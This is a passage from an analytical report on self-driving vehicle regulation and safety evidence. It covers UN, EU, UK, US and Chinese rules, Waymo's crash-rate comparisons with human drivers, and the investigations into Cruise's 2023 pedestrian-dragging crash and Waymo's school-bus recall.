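The EU regulation also suggests an acceptable level of risk of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although makers may use another measure if they can justify it. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, or about 2.7 times as safe as American driving. Demonstrating this level with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. The derogations for driverless vehicles apply only while registrations of a type stay within 1,500 a year, and 1,500 vehicles driving day and night would need more than two years to complete those hours. Before launch, a maker can therefore only argue that its vehicles will meet the suggested level, and it can check whether they do only once they are in use.

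In March 2026 the European Commission cleared the way for unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added test scenarios for it, and the approval authority sets the pass mark. In one scenario, the tester places a small object in the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and near the top of a ramp. This supports the view that fixed tests work best in a narrow operational design domain (ODD). But the object represents the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The manufacturer specifies its size, and so has some influence over how hard the test is.

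Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The wording resembles the test for careless driving in British law, which compares a motorist with a competent and careful driver. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. How much higher it is will depend on the principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles* summarises the responses to a 39-question call for evidence on the principles.

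A British authorisation will also name a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. That company may be the carmaker, a software designer or a joint venture, and the authority will examine its reputation and finances, according to a UK government policy paper on the scheme. In 2025 ministers said they aimed to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

American federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and the UN's duty to argue that risk is reasonable does not meet that requirement. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations, even though American officials helped to write it. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may gain chapters on safety cases, management systems and driving skills. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and self-certification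 stays in place for now.

California regulates self-driving vehicles through permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and general deployment, and a second agency licenses paid passenger services. Applicants describe the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate and the testing they have done, and certify that the vehicle is ready. A 2015 draft of the rules would have required a demonstration drive in front of an independent tester, but the rules for driverless vehicles that took effect in 2018 did not. The state's main controls are its power to suspend permits and its practice of granting them in stages.

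China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems and will apply to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate told the UN working party in January that the national rules were based on the draft Global Technical Regulation but had additional and more detailed provisions. The standard probably includes some test of driving, because China already had recommended standards for testing automated vehicles on tracks and public roads.

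### Who writes the argument

A safety case can include evidence that no driving test produces, such as the wet-road calculation or the engineers' power to stop a launch. The company can also revise it as the vehicle changes. If an update affects only the parking software, the company can revise the claims about parking and show why the other claims still hold.

The main objection to safety cases is that the company being judged writes the argument. It chooses the claims and the evidence, and it knows the system far better than the auditor does. Engineers who set out to show that a product is safe also tend to find reasons to believe it is.

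A safety case can miss a fatal danger even after independent review. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its maker had recently prepared a safety case, which an independent adviser had reviewed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a proper safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway, and treated the work largely as paperwork. The UN rules' audits will therefore help only if the auditors have the time and expertise to challenge the safety case.

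Critics also object that "unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold. SAE International proposed guidance under which a system weakness that appears in service is an unreasonable risk only if analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it presents an unreasonable risk. This specifies what an auditor should analyse, but not how frequent or severe a weakness must be for the risk to be unreasonable.

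The standard of a competent and careful driver is also open to interpretation. Under guidance proposed in July 2026, it is a general concept, and makers should explain how they determine and apply it. One company might compare its system with an attentive driver who takes one second to brake, and another with an attentive driver who takes two. Earlier European drafting was also vague. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) quotes a requirement that the system "shall manage all normal driving situations reasonably expected in the ODD", which leaves readers to interpret "normal" and "reasonably".

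If the authority published a maximum acceptable death rate, it would know in advance what record should make it withdraw approval. Defenders of rules without a number can reply that one would give false precision, and they are right that nobody can measure a death rate before launch, as the EU's figure shows. But without a number, the authority has to decide what risk is unreasonable after people have been hurt, while the company argues that its risk was acceptable.

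Some developers now use a single machine-learning model for everything from recognising objects to deciding how to drive, which makes the auditor's job harder. Japan told the working group in October 2026 that such systems raise concerns because their decisions are hard to interpret, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the causes of their crashes are hard to find. An argument like the one for the shuttle, which goes from perception to planning to braking, has fewer separate steps to support with evidence when one model does it all. The auditor then has to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle, which have the limits of behavioural evidence.

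### The cost of waiting

Demanding more evidence before approval delays self-driving vehicles, and if they are safer than human drivers, more people die because of the delay. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated these additional deaths in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the vehicles once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison over many possible futures, varying how quickly the technology improved and people adopted it.

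In the long run, the 10% policy saved more lives in every future examined, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more. In the short run, it saved more lives in nearly all of them.

A simple calculation, separate from their model, illustrates how early deployment could save lives. Suppose 36,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving. If vehicles that are 10% safer take over a fifth of the driving, they save 720 lives a year. If vehicles that are 90% safer take over half of it, they save 16,200. Reaching that second situation five years sooner would save 81,000 lives, far more than the early vehicles save directly. The case for early deployment is strongest if driving on public roads makes the technology improve sooner. If developers could learn nearly as much from simulation and supervised testing, most of that benefit would disappear.

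Another assumption is that the authority knows when a vehicle has become 10% safer. Demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula in Kalra and Paddock's earlier report. An authority that tried to follow the policy might easily approve a vehicle 10% more dangerous. The direct loss would be modest, at 720 lives a year in the same example, but a visible series of deaths could turn the public against the technology and delay safer versions too.

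Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that fewer total deaths do not by themselves make a vehicle acceptably safe. The vehicle might save many passengers but kill more pedestrians, or cause deaths by driving in a way that would be negligent for a human driver. Kalra and Groves's model measures total deaths but not how the risk is distributed. A supporter of early deployment could accept a separate limit on pedestrian deaths, but checking it would require even more miles of driving.

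### Rules that change with the evidence

RAND proposes that regulators act without proof of safety through adaptive regulation, which means planning from the start to revise the rules as evidence comes in. A regulator might first allow a small fleet to drive at low speed in good weather, require the company to share its data, and state what results would justify more vehicles or a wider range of operating conditions. If the results were bad, it would tighten the limits.

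Parts of a staged approval system already exist. California grants its permits in steps, the EU limits the number of vehicles, and the UN working group has a schedule for amendments. Tying each step to a measured result is harder. For a small fleet, that result would have to be something more common than deaths, such as injuries or hard braking.

The authority would also have to use that evidence when deciding whether to lift the limit. When the European Commission allowed unlimited numbers of self-parking cars, it said that the technology was ready for large-scale production and that UN steering and braking rules now covered it. It did not cite the safety record of vehicles approved under the limit.

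## Crash records of deployed fleets

The most direct way to learn how often an automated driving system (ADS) crashes is to count the crashes of vehicles that already carry the public. So far only Waymo has driven far enough, and published enough data, for outsiders to calculate a crash rate with much precision. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the vehicle), more than 200 times the distance Google's early cars had driven by 2015.

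### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its crash record on a web page that it updates every few months. The figures cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate, and some come from simple division.

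| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

In the first row, for example, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8%. Dividing 55 by 0.948 gives about 58 expected crashes for human drivers, so Waymo had about 3. Its rates for each city are consistent with two of these crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

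The 95% figure is imprecise because it depends on only three crashes. An exact Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The figure for all injuries depends on about 183 crashes, and the same calculation gives a range of 79% to 85%. These ranges account only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count, not for errors in the human benchmark.

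### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA has required ADS operators to file since 2021 under its Standing General Order. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such minor collisions to the police, so Waymo concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, which are recorded more reliably for both Waymo and human drivers. It requests police reports to identify serious injuries.

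The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles without a driver.

It also counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that makes 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An operator's count includes every crash that one of its vehicles was in, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. Compared with 1.9, an ADS exactly as safe as human drivers would appear about 75% more dangerous than they are.

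Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for where in each city its vehicles drive. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre. If they do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs, they average three. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with the five that human drivers would average on the same mix of streets.

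In the last step, Waymo raises the human injury rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is 82% below the adjusted benchmark and 74% below the unadjusted one.

The adjustment is reasonable, because Waymo has to report even alleged injuries. But 32% is a national estimate and the true share may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't adjust the results for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so underreporting by human drivers would make those results understate Waymo's advantage.

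The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Human drivers crash more often late at night, so the benchmark crash rate is too low for a taxi fleet that does much of its business then.

### How independent the studies are

Waymo's web page follows the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Kusano and colleagues wrote the paper for Waymo, and *Traffic Injury Prevention* published it after peer review. Reviewers can judge whether a method is sound, but they don't normally check how many miles a company drove.

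The study sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This type also had the largest reduction in the 2026 figures. Waymo had 15 such injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. An ADS can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has less influence over whether the driver behind hits it.

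The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. The actuarial paper *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) lists nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. The claim rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers in the same regions. They were still 86% and 90% lower when Waymo was compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so its advantage is not just due to newer vehicles.

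Claims don't depend on anyone calling the police. They also measure something slightly different, since people usually claim against the party they blame. But two injury claims are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. Human drivers would have had about 25, and by an exact Poisson interval the true reduction might be as low as 71%.

The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to get the mileage from Waymo, but they read the federal crash reports and decided for themselves which to count. The paper is a preprint, so journal reviewers have not yet approved it.

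The researchers began with 1,692 federal records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped about a quarter, mainly because the incident was not on a public road, the ADS was not driving, or they did not consider it a crash. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the vehicle had no expensive sensors or company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on the answer, and they discussed any case where they did not. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes.

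Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on what the researchers decided to count. The table uses their counts of Waymo's driverless crashes to show how the comparison would change under other rules.

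| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the researchers' choice) | 64 | 1.3 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to police, so the comparison is unfair. Anyone who uses the federal reports without correcting for this difference will get a similar result.

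It seems unlikely that the researchers were lenient enough to account for Waymo's entire advantage over human drivers. Waymo would have needed about 203 police-reportable crashes to match human drivers, which means the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 crashes they judged not reportable. Across all companies, the federal data mention police involvement in only 16% of the crashes the researchers dismissed, compared with 68% of those they marked "yes".

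The estimates for smaller categories are much less certain. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes between driverless Waymos and cyclists. That rate was 19% higher than human drivers', but the interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the rates in the IIHS study give a reduction of 76%. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Part of the difference comes from the adjustment for unreported crashes, and the two studies cover different years. But the IIHS benchmark also covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its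 taxis drive most. Waymo's method is probably closer to a like-for-like comparison, but the IIHS method leaves the company fewer choices to make.

This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate fleets would be, because the studies examine overlapping miles driven by the same company's vehicles. If Waymo was lucky in those years, all of the studies would reflect it. They do show that the result holds under quite different ways of counting.

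### Comparing the mix of crashes

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, which most operators don't publish. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids this problem by studying what kinds of crashes ADSs have rather than how often they crash. A language model sorted the federal reports into the crash types used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Of 2,450 incidents involving an ADS, 828 occurred from 2021 to 2024, the years for which data on human drivers' crashes were available.

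Two differences held under every definition of a reportable crash. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was between 0.19 and 0.56. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

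The mix of crash types can't show that an ADS is safe. A fleet that other drivers often hit from behind would also have a small share of turning crashes, because the rear-end crashes would raise the total. But the pattern fits the rates in the other studies. The model's classifications matched the coded federal data on crash type 74% of the time. Jang showed that misclassification does not explain the result for single-vehicle crashes, but the check for turning crashes was less conclusive.

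One of the paper's warnings about the federal data is that companies record the operator of a driverless vehicle differently. Waymo enters "none" for driverless trips, while Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operations in 2023, entered "remote". An analyst who selects "none" in the operator field to find driverless crashes gets 456 incidents, of which 455 are Waymo's.

Towing is a poor guide to crash severity. In 791 crashes only the ADS vehicle was towed, and in 159 only the other vehicle was. Companies tow any ADS vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even after a light bump. Damage doesn't explain the gap, since the ADS vehicle is usually standing still when the other vehicle hits it.

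Empty vehicles also distort the comparison of injuries. About 52% of driverless vehicles in crashes had nobody on board. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 66% of those with human drivers and 28% of those with driverless vehicles. When the driverless vehicle was occupied, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the gap between 66% and 28%.

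Operators write the descriptions, which omit some details. The model classified 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as too minor to report because the descriptions never mentioned the airbag. Its answers also tended to follow the operator's account of events. In 26 crashes the contact points indicated that the ADS vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. The operator's account may influence human readers too. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag error by checking the separate airbag field as well as the description.

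### What the record shows about deaths

At the 2013 American death rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet must drive almost the same distance, 275 million miles, without a death to match human drivers.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It includes deaths in its category for serious injuries, so none, some or all of the roughly three crashes in that category could have been fatal. Waymo leaves out crashes for which it has not yet obtained the police report. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of any Level 4 vehicle in the federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being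 hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That crash happened after the June cut-off and outside the five areas Waymo counts.

An exact Poisson interval shows what each possible count would allow.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Plausible rate per 100 million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 2.05 |
| 2 | 0.09 to 2.66 |
| 3 | 0.23 to 3.23 |

The 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles lies inside all of these intervals. Compared with that rate, even a record with no deaths would not prove that Waymo's vehicles kill fewer people than human drivers do.

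But the national rate is a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths, while Waymo counts its vehicles' involvement in crashes. The IIHS data, which are a closer match, show that human drivers on ordinary roads in four of Waymo's urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. At that rate, they would be involved in fatal crashes about six times in 271.3 million miles.

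Against this benchmark, zero or one fatal crash would be a statistically significant improvement, while two or three would not. The conclusion therefore depends on the number of fatal crashes, which Waymo has not reported separately. It also depends on the benchmark, which includes lorries and motorcycles, omits Atlanta and gives no extra weight to the streets where Waymo drives most.

For now the best evidence about deaths is indirect. Serious-injury crashes are much closer to fatal crashes than minor ones are, and a reduction of at least 85% in them would be surprising if the fleet killed people as often as human drivers do. Waymo also cites simulations based on real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are limited as evidence because Waymo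 ran the simulations itself.

### Objections to the record

Critics quoted in a Los Angeles Times report, which Quartz summarised, point out that the vehicles travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo answers that the human drivers in its benchmark come from the same areas. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to those areas. None of the five gets much snow, for example, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

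A good record in five areas does not automatically carry over to a sixth. Actuaries handle this by mixing a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities, giving the city's own rate more weight as its data grow. In Jang's actuarial model, the weights for Waymo's individual cities were only 0.12 to 0.46, so most of each estimate still came from the average. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo (2026) reported in its previous update no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles, where human drivers would have been expected to have 1.2. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 30% of the time. For injuries of any kind, however, Atlanta's rate was already 86% below the benchmark, a statistically significant difference.

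Another objection is that the total pools many software versions. Jang argues that each release changes the risk abruptly, so that to an insurer the Waymo of mid-2023 and the Waymo of mid-2024 are different drivers. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting it by version would leave too few crashes in each part.

The two most recent updates allow a rough check of Waymo's recent software. The reductions imply about 3 serious crashes up to March 2026, where human drivers would have had 50, and still about 3 up to June, where human drivers would have had 58. So in the roughly 50 million miles between April and June, human drivers would have had about eight serious crashes and Waymo apparently had none. If the recent software were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of having no serious crashes over that distance would be about 1 in 3,000. A recent crash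 could be missing from the count because of missing police reports, but one or two would not change the conclusion much. This is good evidence about the safety of the versions in use that spring, though it doesn't rule out a fault in the next version.

Quartz also reports calls for more independent evaluation, because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The crash reports are public, and anyone can download the list that Waymo uses, but the mileage is harder to verify. In the IIHS study, however, Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if it had driven fewer than 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported. A taxi business would find it difficult to hide an exaggeration that large. Unreported crashes are a more realistic worry, since NHTSA has already taken action against Cruise for failing to report one fully.

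Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an outside review of the reports, covers 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. When Waymo's vehicles contributed to a crash, it was nearly always by being too cautious or stopping in the wrong place.

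Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers omits crashes in which nothing touches its vehicle. In October 2025, for example, a driver swerved round a Waymo that had stopped on a freeway and collided with a pickup truck. Waymo leaves out such crashes because police records don't list untouched vehicles either, so counting them would make the comparison inconsistent. But if driverless vehicles stop in awkward places more often than people do, the comparison won't show the extra crashes among drivers trying to avoid them.

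Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's vehicles from behind at a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, although with 13 crashes the result falls just short of statistical significance. This counts against a similar suspicion about the rear-end crashes, that Waymo's vehicles brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind, which would make such crashes unusually common.

Waymo's vehicles can also request advice from remote staff in unusual situations, and some people doubt that this counts as autonomous driving. The distinction hardly matters to passengers and pedestrians, because the crash rate measures the whole service. It matters more to anyone certifying the system, because the record is evidence about the software and the staff together. A company that cut the staff, or assigned more vehicles to each of them, would change the service's risk. The federal data make this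 hard to study, since they don't distinguish between advising a vehicle remotely and steering it.

Empty vehicles lower the injury rate, because a taxi with nobody inside can't injure its occupants. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that the reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82%. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, counting only miles with a passenger would double its injury crash rate to 1.34 per million miles, still 64% below the benchmark.

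Teoh and colleagues say that crashing less often than the average human driver does not by itself make a vehicle "safe". British law requires the stricter standard of a careful and competent driver, but nobody has measured how often such drivers crash per mile, because mileage records don't show who was paying attention. Waymo uses its crash record to check, after deployment, whether its safety case was right, and says the record is not meant to settle what level of safety is acceptable.

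### Why other operators' records support less

The same calculation is not possible for any other company. Operators must report crashes, but no national rule requires them to report miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and the others do not, so nobody outside those companies can work out their crash rates per mile.

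The safety record of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is hard to judge without its mileage. Teoh and colleagues found ten police-reportable crashes of Zoox vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in their study had about ten such crashes per 2.5 million miles, so Zoox's record was excellent if it drove ten million miles in that time and poor if it drove one million. Almost all of the Zoox crashes happened with a human driver on board, so they provide little evidence of how the vehicles perform without one.

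Tesla has a much longer record with its driver-assistance features than with driverless taxis, but those supervised miles can't substitute for driverless ones. Baidu runs its robotaxis mainly in China, where the American reporting rule doesn't apply, so its crashes there don't appear in the federal database that the IIHS study and Jang's comparison rely on.

Some of Cruise's mileage became public because California collected it from companies with permits to carry passengers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used it to compare crash rates in San Francisco. Cruise, with about 750,000 reported driverless miles, had a higher crash rate than Waymo, with about a million. Distances that short support only tentative conclusions, but the difference between two companies in the same city is a good reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about driverless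 vehicles in general.

Without mileage data, Jang's comparison of crash types is the best available for companies other than Waymo, but its numbers are also small. With Waymo excluded, ADS vehicles still ran into others only about 14 times for every 100 times others ran into them, with an interval of 0 to 45.

NHTSA's crash reports became somewhat easier to use in June 2025, when the agency brought its damage thresholds for reporting closer to those for human drivers. This should remove many trivial incidents. Teoh and colleagues want the agency to also require every operator to report its miles by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They warn that reading each report by hand, as they did, will soon be impractical as fleets grow.

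## Individual failures and what the tests had missed

Crash records show how often a fleet crashes but little about why. Official investigations, recall filings and reports that companies commission can trace a single failure to its cause. The vehicles in the following cases were all in driverless service when they failed, so earlier testing had either missed the fault or not covered it.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

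On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

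Cruise (2024) later released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The table uses Exponent's timings, which Koopman (2024) combined into a single sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
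| 5.3 before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 before | The software commands braking | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 after | The car moves off again | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

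The first impact was hard to avoid. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car had earlier warnings. Its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her, but the software had checked only whether other road users would enter the car's path, not whether they might hit each other. The car had also more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

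The second movement is much harder to excuse. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

The software chose its response according to where it located the impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. But the woman was so close to the bumper that the laser sensors used to locate the impact could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over to the edge of the road. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not treat that lane as a place to stop. The car stopped 20 feet later only because its wheels were turning at different rates, which triggered a separate safety response.

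Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction. Engineers expect a Level 4 vehicle to pull over after a problem, and in most situations this is safer than blocking a lane. Cruise's designers had automated this response without a reliable way to tell whether someone was under the car.

### Which tests could have found the Cruise fault

Cruise had permits from California to operate without a safety driver and to charge for rides, and the state had not required a demonstration drive.

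A scenario test that ends at the collision would have missed this fault. For example, a vehicle that collides in the University of Michigan's licence-style test fails the case, whatever it does next. A simulation that gives the software everyone's exact position would also have missed the fault, because the software misjudged where the woman was. The most promising test would have been on a track, with a dummy lying close to the bumper and the car free to continue after the impact. An auditor of the safety case might have found the problem without any driving, by asking how the software checks that nobody is underneath the car before it moves off.

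Road testing was unlikely to reveal the fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of it once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million miles in total, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one such collision at the higher frequency and 5% at the lower one. Even knowing what to look for, Cruise took three weeks to reach its estimate from old driving data and simulations.

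The recall covered all 950 copies of the driverless software. Cruise said the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Koopman goes further and recommends that a car wait for remote staff after a collision. Cruise's staff connected to the car within five seconds, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day with NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and other officials, Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed it. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. Cruise's staff did not bring up the dragging themselves in the initial meetings with state and federal regulators. Journalists saw a shorter video that left out the dragging.

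Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it sent to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise stopped its whole driverless fleet two days later. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. However, it was working for Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators, so its finding about intent deserves some caution.

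The omission also matters to anyone who uses the federal crash data, because operators write the crash descriptions. An analyst who read only Cruise's first two reports would not have learned about the part of the crash that the car could most clearly have avoided.

### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals end. Any driving test could include this basic rule. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a driverless Waymo going round a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

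NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a Waymo would sometimes stop correctly for a school bus, calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

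No federal test covers this behaviour, and even if the previous version had passed one, that result would have been out of date once the new release was on the road.

A rough calculation suggests an ordinary driving test could easily have missed the fault in the new version as well. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week, they would have met about 18,000 in the nine weeks between the software's wide release in mid-September and the end of the repair. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, or one per 1,500 buses. A test with 50 randomly chosen encounters would then have had a 97% chance of finding no violations. If only one violation in ten led to a citation, the chance would still have been about 72%.

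Testers could have improved those odds by staging the situations in which a stopped Waymo might seem to be in the way. They would also have had to keep the bus there long enough to see whether the car stayed stopped, because a test that ended when the car stopped would have counted as a pass. They would need to repeat these tests for every release that changed how the software predicted or planned.

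Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. Its safety chief said that the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, which had documented 19 violations, asked Waymo to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused.

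By January 2026, at least four more violations had occurred in Austin since the update, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

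Waymo replied in a statement that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation may not lead to a citation if no camera records it.

### A wrong answer from remote staff

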